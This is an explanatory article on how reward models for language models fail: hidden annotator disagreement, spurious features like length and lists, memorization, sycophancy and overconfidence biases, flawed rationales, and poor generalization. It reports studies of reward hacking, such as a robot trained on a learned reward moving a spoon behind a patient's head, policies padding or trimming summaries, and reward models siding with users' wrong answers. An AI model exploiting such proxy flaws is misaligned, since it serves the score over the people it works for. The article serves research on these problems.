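The difference comes from what the researchers call hidden context, which is anything that affects the choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. Take two responses, A and B. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A by 0.1 units of utility, 40% prefer B by 0.9, and everyone always picks their favorite. If d is A's score minus B's, the average training loss is:

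−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

This is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The reward model therefore ranks A first. But B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30.

The strengths of the preferences, 0.1 and 0.9, don't appear in the loss. If we swap them, so that the majority cares a great deal and the minority hardly at all, the labels stay the same, but A now has the higher average utility. No training method could use these choices to distinguish the two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no method can be sure of ranking responses by average utility.

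The example depends on people always picking their favorite. If they choose less consistently when the difference is small, their choices also reflect how strong their preferences are. Suppose each annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to that person's own utilities. Those who prefer A by 0.1 then choose it 52% of the time, and those who prefer B by 0.9 choose it 71% of the time. A wins only 43% of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks B first, which matches the ranking by average utility. The researchers proved that the two rankings also match when people's deviations from the average are independent and equally spread for every response.

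Suppose a company runs a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. It asks its customers whether they want to read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. The majority gains a little, while poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

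Borda count is the same as majority rule when there are two responses, but with three or more they can differ, and annotators can gain by lying. In the sleep example, 60 of 100 users prefer the short answer to the long one. Suppose all 100 rank the wine answer last. The short answer then beats the long one 60% of the time and the wine answer every time, so its Borda count is 0.8, while the long answer's is 0.7. If the other 40 users falsely claim to prefer the wine answer to the short one, the short answer's count drops to 0.6 and the long answer wins, even though 60% of users still rank the short answer first.

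Hidden context can also come from the instructions that annotators receive. In a dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, annotators labeled half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. The combined data did not indicate which instruction the annotator had followed for each label.

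### What developers can do about it

One option is to predict a distribution of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output either an average and a spread or a probability for each of several possible scores. A wide spread is a sign that hidden context may matter. The distribution also allows cautious scoring. When the researchers judged each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the average, the share of jailbreaks where one model preferred the harmful answer fell from 32% to 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%.

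Zhang and colleagues improved on this method by training on all the annotators' votes, including ties and the strength of each preference. On MultiPref, their version was as accurate as a standard reward model. It ranked divisive pairs above agreed ones 62% of the time, which is better than chance but not good enough to rely on.

Researchers count different things as disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the share of annotators who chose each response as the training signal. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logically inconsistent labels as errors. It models milder disagreement, such as when two annotators prefer the same response but one rates the rejected response "normal" and the other rates it "bad".

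A distribution of scores doesn't determine which response to favor. Scoring by the 1st percentile effectively gives a veto to whichever people or criteria rate a response lowest. That makes sense for dangerous requests, but not for deciding whether to use headings.

Halpern and colleagues propose training an ensemble of reward models whose votes match those of the population. They call the ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward models that rank a response first equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer the short answer about sleep, three out of five reward models should rank it first. The developer then trains a separate policy on each reward model. The chatbot can show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its share of the votes.

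How many reward models a developer needs depends on how closely they want to match the annotators' votes, not on the number of annotators. In experiments on four datasets, ensembles of two to four reward models matched the votes better than any single ranking could. That comparison treats a single reward model as voting 100% for its preferred response. However, a single Bradley-Terry model can also represent a 60–40 split, by giving the two responses rewards that differ by 0.41. The main advantage of an ensemble is therefore that it can produce policies that suit different people.

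Matching the vote totals on pairs of responses doesn't determine which users hold which views. If half the users prefer short answers and half prefer bullet points, you can't tell from the totals whether these are the same people. The totals also don't determine how many users would rank each response first among three or more. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested questions, a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than mirroring the population.

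A personalized reward model goes further and predicts what each user wants. *Personalized RewardBench* tests this with 2,830 questions. Each comes with the user's earlier posts and a list of what that user wanted from the answer. For each question, a language model wrote one answer to satisfy the list and another that deliberately didn't. With no information about the user, the best reward model picked the answer that satisfied the list 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic, partly because many personal wishes overlap with general good sense. A language model given the list picked correctly 98% to 99% of the time.

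Real users rarely supply such a list, so the hard part is inferring it. Standard reward models became less accurate when given the user's raw history, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch with how the models were trained. Adding a separate model that predicted the list from the history made up for this loss, and often made the reward models more accurate than they were without any history.

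People also don't always want personalized answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 87 people compare pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer drew on memories of the user and the other did not. When the model had ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memories 39% of the time and the one without 42%. When the instructions encouraged the model to use memories whenever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%.

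A developer can also keep a single ranking and defend majority rule. A chatbot needs some default behavior, and majority rule gives everyone's preference the same weight. Counting strength of feeling would help the low-income students, but it would also reward exaggeration, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The case for majority rule is weaker when the same people are always outvoted. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work showing that majority voting can under-represent demographic groups, and treats the choice of voting rule as a moral decision. Training can also magnify a narrow majority. With the 60–40 split above and a starting model that writes A and B equally often, the best policy writes A 60% of the time when β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 1, and 98% of the time when β is 0.1.

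### An error or an undecided question

When annotators disagree, the reward model is wrong if the developer has said how to combine people's preferences and the scores don't follow that rule. If the scores are supposed to predict users' choices, the sleep scores are wrong, because most users prefer the short answer. If the rule is average utility, ranking A above B is wrong too, but more comparisons wouldn't reveal the mistake. The developer would have to ask people how much the difference matters to them.

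Sometimes the labels are at fault. If annotators contradict themselves or interpret "helpful" in different ways, the developer can repeat some questions and rewrite the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating questions catches only the self-contradictions, since someone can apply an unintended meaning of "helpful" consistently. Even when annotators agree, their labels can fail to reflect what the developer intended, which is a separate fault. If the prompt is vague, the chatbot may do better to ask what the user meant.

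In the Pell Grant case, the reward model may have made no error, since it correctly predicts what most customers choose. Whether it ranks the answers correctly depends on whether a small benefit to many students outweighs a large loss to a few, and more data or training can't settle that. Bradley-Terry training builds in an answer even if the developer never considers the question, because it applies something close to Borda count to the preferences of whichever annotators the developer hired.

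## Does it prefer good responses for the right reasons?

A reward model can match annotators' choices without relying on what the annotators cared about. If annotators prefer accurate responses, and accurate responses also tend to be long, a reward model can predict many of the choices from length alone, which is then a spurious feature.

### How a spurious feature gets in

Suppose annotators always choose the more accurate of two responses and pay no attention to length. In 70% of the pairs, the more accurate response happens to be the longer one. The reward model is bad at checking facts. Its estimate of which response is more accurate is right only 60% of the time, whether or not the better response is longer. Training loss is smallest when the score gap equals the log-odds that annotators chose the response, so each clue adds its own amount to the gap:

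points for seeming more accurate = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41

points for being longer = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

The reward model gives length twice as many points as apparent accuracy, so when the two conflict, it scores the longer response higher. Relying on length raises the share of pairs it ranks correctly from 60% to 70%, and the improvement holds for new pairs from the same source. But if a policy pads an answer without improving it, the padded version scores 0.85 higher.

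A reward model that judged facts better would depend less on length. If its factual judgments were right 80% of the time, they would be worth 1.39 points and outweigh length. If they were always right, length would add nothing to the prediction. We should therefore expect shortcuts mainly where quality is hard to judge.

Real preference data contains many such patterns. Research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) found that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for simple features that predict the labels in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The search found length thresholds and counts of list items and formatting marks. In one part of the benchmark, longer and more heavily formatted responses tended to be the rejected ones, so a shortcut that helps on one set of pairs can hurt on another.

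### Spurious or overweighted?

A feature that raises scores isn't always spurious. Headings, for example, may help some readers find the advice they need. The test is to change the feature, keep everything else the same and see whether the quality the reward model is meant to measure changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) separates "causal" attributes of an answer from spurious ones in this way. It approximates these changes with rewrites by a language model, because perfectly controlled changes to a text are impossible.

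In the sleep example, suppose users compare two copies of the short answer, one with headings and one without. If users split evenly, the headings are spurious and should earn no points. If 55% prefer the copy with headings, the headings should earn ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 points. A reward model that gives them a full point is rewarding something users do value, but far too strongly, since a full point would be right only if 73% of users preferred the headings.

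In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues ran this kind of test on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they used a language model to write 100 pairs of responses that differed mainly in that feature, and three people judged each pair. The researchers then compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models.

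The reward models disagreed with people least often about lists, since both usually favored the version with a list. List formatting is therefore a legitimate feature if the standard is what people pick in a quick comparison. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

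The researchers also looked at 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. When only one was structured as a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers suspect that training amplifies weak patterns like these.

Treating a legitimate feature as spurious can make a reward model worse. The researchers retrained the reward models with extra pairs of responses in which the one with a given feature always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user, which people had favored more than the reward models did.

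### High accuracy and bad behavior

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) showed early on that a reward model can do very well on held-out pairs and still be useless for training. The researchers used a true reward function for simulated robots to label about 52,000 pairs of movements, and trained a reward model on the labels. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

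| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding examples, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favor spoon positions further toward the back of the patient's head, when it should have learned to favor positions closer to the mouth. Both rules fit the labels equally well as long as the spoon stayed in front of the face. The trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

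The learned reward gave the bad feeding policy 277 points and the good one only 124, so the training algorithm was working as intended when it found the bad policy.

The reward model for the reaching task also received the robot's joint angles and speeds, which didn't affect the true reward. When the researchers removed these inputs, the policy improved dramatically, while accuracy on held-out pairs rose only slightly. In some of their other experiments, the policy was worse when accuracy was higher. Chatbot developers can't remove distracting features so easily, because every response has a length and a style.

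### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven and colleagues looked for shortcuts in text by asking how much a reward model's verdict on a pair depends on having trained on that pair. They define a pair's counterfactual memorization as:

average probability given to the human choice by reward models trained on the pair − the same average for reward models not trained on it

If the average is 0.9 for reward models trained on a pair and 0.4 for those that weren't, memorization is 0.5. Such a pair is an exception to the patterns in the rest of the data, since models that haven't trained on it tend to prefer the wrong response. A pair with little memorization may be easy, with averages of 0.95 and 0.9, or hard, with averages of 0.5 and 0.45. The researchers therefore also analyzed the two averages separately.

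They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each dataset, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other five. They kept all of a user's pairs together, so a reward model could not learn someone's tastes from one pair and apply them to a held-out one. One dataset, PRISM, has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people, who rated responses by 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. The other, the English part of Community Alignment, has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States. One language model wrote all of its responses.

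The researchers then measured 84 features of each response, such as length, politeness and whether it refused the request, and added the datasets' own records about users and models. They trained a small neural network to predict each pair's averages from these features and calculated how much each feature contributed. The network explained 33% to 63% of the variation, depending on the dataset and the quantity it was predicting.

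One of the strongest predictors of memorization was how much more the user had liked the winning response than the losing one. After training on a pair, reward models gave the winner a higher probability when this difference was bigger. On held-out pairs, a bigger difference hardly increased the probability. The researchers consider this a waste of memorization, since a good reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorize only the subtle ones. For PRISM, the training loss included a term that required larger score gaps on pairs with larger rating gaps, which may explain part of the effect. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term.

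In PRISM, the best predictor was which language model had written each response. The reward models favored the writing of certain language models, generally ones that people liked too. When a favored model's response lost, the reward models did much worse on the pair if they hadn't trained on it, because they had learned which language models usually write well and memorized the exceptions in their training data.

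In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed, but almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less schooling. The researchers therefore treat the effect as an artifact of how the dataset was assembled. These users may also have had different preferences, in which case the problem is closer to annotator disagreement than to a spurious feature.

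On held-out pairs, the reward models also tended to favor responses that were longer or did what the user asked. When the better response was short or a refusal, they were much more likely to get the pair right if they had trained on it. Some winning responses in the most heavily memorized PRISM pairs were a single word.

These reward models were far smaller than the leading ones. Each had 1 billion parameters, and training adjusted only a set of added weights about 2% that size. The researchers found the same patterns when they repeated the PRISM analysis with 3-billion-parameter models, but they held each pair out only twice. They also trained for three passes through the data, although performance on unseen pairs was best after one, so a typical reward model may memorize less. The estimates for individual pairs are noisy because the main experiment had only five held-out results per pair.

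### Biases in leading reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2. Four were recent, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The fifth was older and based on the language model DeBERTa.

To test for length bias, the researchers had a language model solve grade-school math problems and checked how often each reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one. They then padded the correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477. To test for overconfidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers. They also changed the order of multiple-choice options, and had users suggest a wrong answer to questions whose answers the reward model had otherwise ranked correctly. Finally, they correlated scores with how typical each response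 was of one language model's writing rather than others'.

They also tried a simple repair. To remove length bias, for example, they recorded the reward model's activations on padded and concise solutions and took the difference between the two averages. This difference defines a direction in activation space, and they removed the part of each activation that lay along it before the reward model computed its score. The repair needs only a few hundred examples and no retraining.

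| Bias | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Change in accuracy when the correct solution is padded | +34 points (older model), −8 to −25 (recent ones) | +1 (older model), −3 to −6 (recent ones) |
| Overconfidence | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | 9 to 31 points | −4 to 2 points |
| Answer order | Variation in accuracy across four positions (standard deviation) | 1 to 28 points | 1 to 16 points |
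| Sycophancy | How often the reward model sides with a user's wrong answer | 24% to 63% | No clean repair |
| Model style | Average strength of correlation with a language model's style | 0.08 to 0.12 | No clean repair |

The older reward model rewarded padding, while the recent ones penalized it. Their developers had chosen training data to discourage a preference for long responses, and they seem to have overcorrected. Brevity and confidence are good qualities in a math answer, but these reward models often ranked them above correctness. The top-ranked model on RewardBench 2 scored a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one on only 27% of the multiple-choice math questions.

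The repair worked well for length and overconfidence. It greatly reduced the effect of answer order in the older model, but only slightly or not at all in most of the others. It failed for sycophancy because reward models that sided less often with users who were wrong also sided less often with users who were right, or got worse in other ways. The researchers think model style is just as hard to separate from content. Its average correlation with the scores is weak, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

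Together, the repairs for length, overconfidence and answer order lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions to math problems, the length repair raised the share of correct picks from 62.1% to 62.8%. The gain was small even though the length bias looked large in the tests, perhaps because ordinary solutions to the same problem seldom differ nearly threefold in length.

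### Right verdict, wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out their reasons, so researchers can compare those reasons with the ones people gave. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, using pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed reasons for 26% of its correct verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters for 44%. In one example, a model picked the better account of the French Revolution because of its structure and said that both accounts were factually correct. An annotator had rejected the other account for its historical errors.

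The same language models rarely reached correct answers to math problems through invalid reasoning. A math problem has many possible answers, but a comparison has only two, so a guess is right half the time. If a judge used sound reasoning to decide 60% of the pairs correctly and guessed on the rest, it would be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts would be lucky guesses. Training that rewards only the verdict would reward those guesses as much as the sound judgments.

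*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, proposes a measure called rationale consistency. The team used GPT-5 to break the human explanations for 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into separate, specific criticisms, about four per pair. The judge under test must list a fixed number of reasons, such as five, before its verdict. Another language model matches these reasons to the human criticisms, using each reason at most once, and grades each match from 0 to 1. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human criticisms that the judge also made.

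In one case, a user wanted ads of no more than 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the same response as the human expert. o3's reasons included that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name, and its explanation matched three of the four human criticisms. o3-mini's reasons included the chosen response's emoji and its heading, which described the ads as under 100 characters. Its explanation matched none of the human criticisms.

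The best of 19 language models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

Training one reward model on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. The researchers then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a reward for matching the human criticisms, so the model had to do both to get any reward. Rationale consistency rose to 0.37, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. On a separate set of creative-writing pairs, rationale consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25.

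The change also improved the verdicts. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, was 82.0%, compared with 75.7% for training on verdicts alone. On a creative-writing test, policies trained with the changed reward model scored 69%, and those trained with the verdict-only model scored 62%. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the reward model began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

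A judge can reason well and still have low rationale consistency, because it gets no credit for a real flaw that the annotators missed. It can also score high by listing reasons that didn't lead to its verdict, since a language model can pick a winner first and justify it afterward. The better verdicts and policies are indirect evidence that the training changed more than the explanations. The paper calls correct verdicts with bad reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to an AI system that hides its goals during training, and these experiments provide no evidence of that.

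### What the tests show about cause

The easiest test for length bias is to compare the average scores of long and short responses, but the long ones may also be better. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this problem with a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a movie review starts with a vowel. The researchers added typos only to the reviews that did, and the average scores then made it look as if the reward model penalized opening vowels.

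Editing the same response avoids this problem if the edit changes only one thing, but it often changes more. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these reviews to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A second rewrite can correct for this. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that started with a vowel. Neither rewrite had typos, and both scored −5.6, so the vowel made no difference.

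Double rewriting works if the rewriter makes the same kinds of side changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the score equally with or without the feature. The first condition is doubtful for length, because lengthening a response tends to add material and shortening it tends to cut some. Still, when Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models, they found much smaller effects of length with double rewriting than by comparing averages. They conclude that much of the reported length bias may come from poor measurement.

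Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewrites, but *One Bias After Another* used single rewrites for its padded math solutions. Recent reward models may therefore have penalized those solutions partly for clumsy or mistaken additions. Even a perfect edit shows only that a feature affects the score. To find out whether the feature is spurious, someone has to judge the same pairs against the target, as people did in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study.

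Regression on features, as in the memorization study, can screen dozens of features at once in ordinary responses without rewriting them. But it finds associations, and a feature may be a proxy for something nobody measured. In PRISM, for example, the identity of the language model could partly reflect how accurate its answers were, which none of the 84 features captured directly. If so, some of the reward models' reliance on the language model's identity may have been reasonable.

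Retraining with and without a pair can show that training on the pair raised the probability of the human choice, but not which property of the pair was responsible. Researchers can investigate a property by changing how often responses with that property win in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues did roughly this by adding extra pairs, and the reward models favored jargon less after training on pairs in which it lost.

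## How does it score text unlike its training data?

Adding the right pairs to the training data can make a reward model favor jargon less, but the developer has to know which pairs to add. No dataset covers everything a reward model will score. Users raise new subjects, new language models write in new styles, and training pushes the policy toward responses unlike any annotators labeled.

All of these are forms of distribution shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the shift caused by training as a version of covariate shift, a statistical term for when the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, the answers about sleep are as good in French as in English, so a reward model should rank the French versions in the same order. If French users wanted different advice, the right ranking would change too, and the problem would be differing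 preferences.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

The prompt, the response or both can be unlike the training data. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of each case. The test used a public reward model and a set of human choices between summaries, with the text to summarize as the prompt and the summary as the response. The reward model had trained on similar data in English, so the researchers machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German to make them unfamiliar.

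They measured accuracy and calibration. A well-calibrated reward model whose score gaps imply 80% confidence on 100 pairs should rank 80 of them correctly. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted the pairs into ten groups by confidence and averaged the differences between each group's confidence and accuracy.

| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
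| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by only 2. Some of the drop may come from translation mistakes that changed which summary was better.

LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random to vary the size of the shift. When they changed a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they changed many, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on normal text. Good calibration on garbled text isn't very useful, because it mostly means that the reward model has low confidence and is often wrong. The translated summaries gave results like those for changing about 15% of the words,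 a level at which the reward model is overconfident. The researchers do not claim that random word changes resemble any real shift, and they note that the human label may no longer apply to a badly garbled summary.

Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. If a reward model can still rank summaries of an unreadable post, it must be judging them partly by the summaries alone. That makes it robust to strange prompts but less reliable when the prompt determines which response is best. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this in *RMGAP* by generating four responses in different styles and then writing a prompt that only one of them suited. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response 49% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

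Having a new language model write the responses is a less drastic change of style than translation, but a more common one. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models on responses by 17 language models, using another public reward model as the gold reward. They then tested the reward models on new prompts, with responses from either the same 17 language models or four others. Agreement with the gold ranking, measured by Kendall's τ (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order), fell from 0.705 with the original 17 to 0.587 with the four new ones. If there were no ties, the share of pairs ordered correctly fell from 85% to 79%. The new models' responses may also have been closer in quality, which would make them harder to rank whatever their style.

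Hong and colleagues think the cause is the size of the reward model's internal activations. A score depends on both the direction and the size of the final activation. Standard training widens the gaps between scores partly by spreading out these sizes, which then vary differently on unfamiliar text. To counter this, they add a penalty that pulls the sum of the scores in each training batch toward zero. The penalty improved agreement with the gold reward on all their test sets. On a public benchmark, the strongest penalty they tried raised accuracy on the hardest pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on the easiest from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy stayed at 70%.

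A reward model's accuracy can fall more when the subject changes than when the style does. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained standard reward models on general chat data. The models' accuracy averaged 75.2% on held-out chat pairs, 66.5% after GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the responses, and 62.1% on math and code. Reward models trained only on math reached 97.1% on held-out math pairs but 50.5% on chat and code, which is no better than guessing.

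A reward model's skill seems to carry over better to subjects similar to those it was trained on. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a reward model trained to grade the steps of math solutions also worked for physics and chemistry but did much worse on psychology and history. Generative reward models still have this problem. *RM-OPD* (2026) combines three specialist judges into one generative reward model. On ordinary chat, which was outside the specialists' subjects, the combined model scored 61.0%, compared with 59.4% for the model it started from. On one creative-writing test, it did worse than a reward model trained on the same mix of subjects in the usual way.

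### Many reward models fit the same data

Suppose every labeled answer about sleep recommends a bedtime between 9 p.m. and midnight, and annotators always prefer the earlier one. One reward model might learn that earlier is better, while another learns that closer to 9 p.m. is better. They rank every pair in the data identically, but the first scores a 5 p.m. bedtime above all the bedtimes in the data and the second scores it below them. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the data and the training method allow many solutions that do equally well on familiar text but differ on other text.

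Razin and colleagues produced an extreme case by comparing two ways of computing a reward from the same language model. One is the standard added layer, which makes an explicit reward model. The other, which *Direct Preference Optimization* relies on, makes an implicit one from the model's own probabilities:

reward = β × log(probability of the response after training / probability before training)

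The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same pairs, with the same loss. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. In every pair, the preferred response was one of four handwritten responses that agreed, and the rejected response was one of four that disagreed. Both kinds of model learned to rank these responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only 2% correctly.

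Training an explicit reward model raises the score of any response whose activation resembles the winner's, and activations largely reflect meaning. Training an implicit reward model raises the probability of the winner's exact words, which can lower the probability of other words that would have fit there. A paraphrase uses those other words, so its reward can fall. But explicit models aren't always more robust. Among the reward models trained on chat data, the implicit models averaged 72.0% on math and code, about 10 points better than the explicit models.

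Reward models can also diverge when they differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes. The seed determined each copy's initial weights and which sample of a large text collection it learned from. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each copy, again changing only the seed, for a total of 25 per size.

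On held-out pairs, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more about which of a policy's outputs was best. Given 16 responses to one prompt, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time. When a reward model picked a response, others from the same pretraining run rated it higher than reward models from other runs did. This gap persisted at the largest size, 3 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree even more about the policy's outputs, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

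This kind of disagreement can guide testing. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) search a large pool of unlabeled prompts for the cases where two reward models disagree most, and send only those to a trusted judge. This saves labeling effort, but it can't find an error that both reward models make.

Reward models can give a response different scores without disagreeing about how it compares with other responses. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) reports that ten reward models trained with identical settings on the same data gave widely varying scores to one short answer about who created Superman. Some of that variation may be harmless, since each reward model can add its own constant to all of a prompt's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by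 training the two scores in each pair to add up to roughly zero.

### What ensembles fix

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should help. In the bedtime example, suppose four reward models score the 5 p.m. bedtime at −1 and a fifth scores it at 4. The average is 0, so the fifth model's mistake has less effect on the score. A more cautious rule subtracts the standard deviation of 2 from the average, giving −2. But if all five models learned that earlier is better and score the bedtime at 4, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 0, so neither rule lowers the score.

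Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of several summaries and measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy. It won 85.3% of the time on average with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five models from the same pretraining run, and 90% with an ensemble of five from separate pretraining runs. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. A language model that had not seen that data also favored the ensembles, but it detected more overoptimization in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

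Some errors persisted in every ensemble. About 8% of both the winning and the losing responses in the helpfulness data had a certain list format. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble from five pretraining runs, about half of the policy's responses had it. Reddit summaries doubled in length. On a third task, where the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

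The researchers' explanation is that members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases but can all extrapolate in the same way far from the training data. Their agreement there is misleading because it looks the same as agreement based on evidence. Banerjee and colleagues' results have a similar limit. In a simulation with three possible responses, penalizing uncertain scores cut the chance of ending up with a worse policy than the original from 39% to 0.15%, but the simulation rules out a shared bias by assuming that each score is correct on average and that errors on different responses are independent.

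Pretraining five language models is expensive, so later work has looked for cheaper ensembles. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including one network with multiple output layers, sets of small added weights, and averaging the parameters of separately trained reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the last two methods vary only the later stage of training. These methods therefore lack the kind of diversity that helped most in the experiments.

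### Values inherited from pretraining

How a reward model extrapolates also depends on the language model it started as. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2.

Researchers can have a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Unlike sampling a few responses, this is guaranteed to find the highest- and lowest-scoring single-token answers. A Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

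To test whether this pattern was general, the researchers used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into "agency" words about individual goals, such as "success" and "skills", and "communion" words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". All ten reward models scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher as answers to "best" than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. For "worst", the pattern reversed, as one would expect if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly.

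Both groups of reward models favored communion words over agency words, but the Gemma-based ones did so more strongly. On average, their ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based ones. The two groups also differed on a second dictionary, of moral terms, but those differences are harder to interpret. For instance, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than the Gemma-based ones did, whether the question was about the best thing or the worst.

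The same split existed before any reward training. The researchers looked at the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to 82 of the words. Llama favored agency words as answers to "best", and Gemma favored communion words. This was true of both the versions trained to follow instructions and the earlier versions that had only been pretrained.

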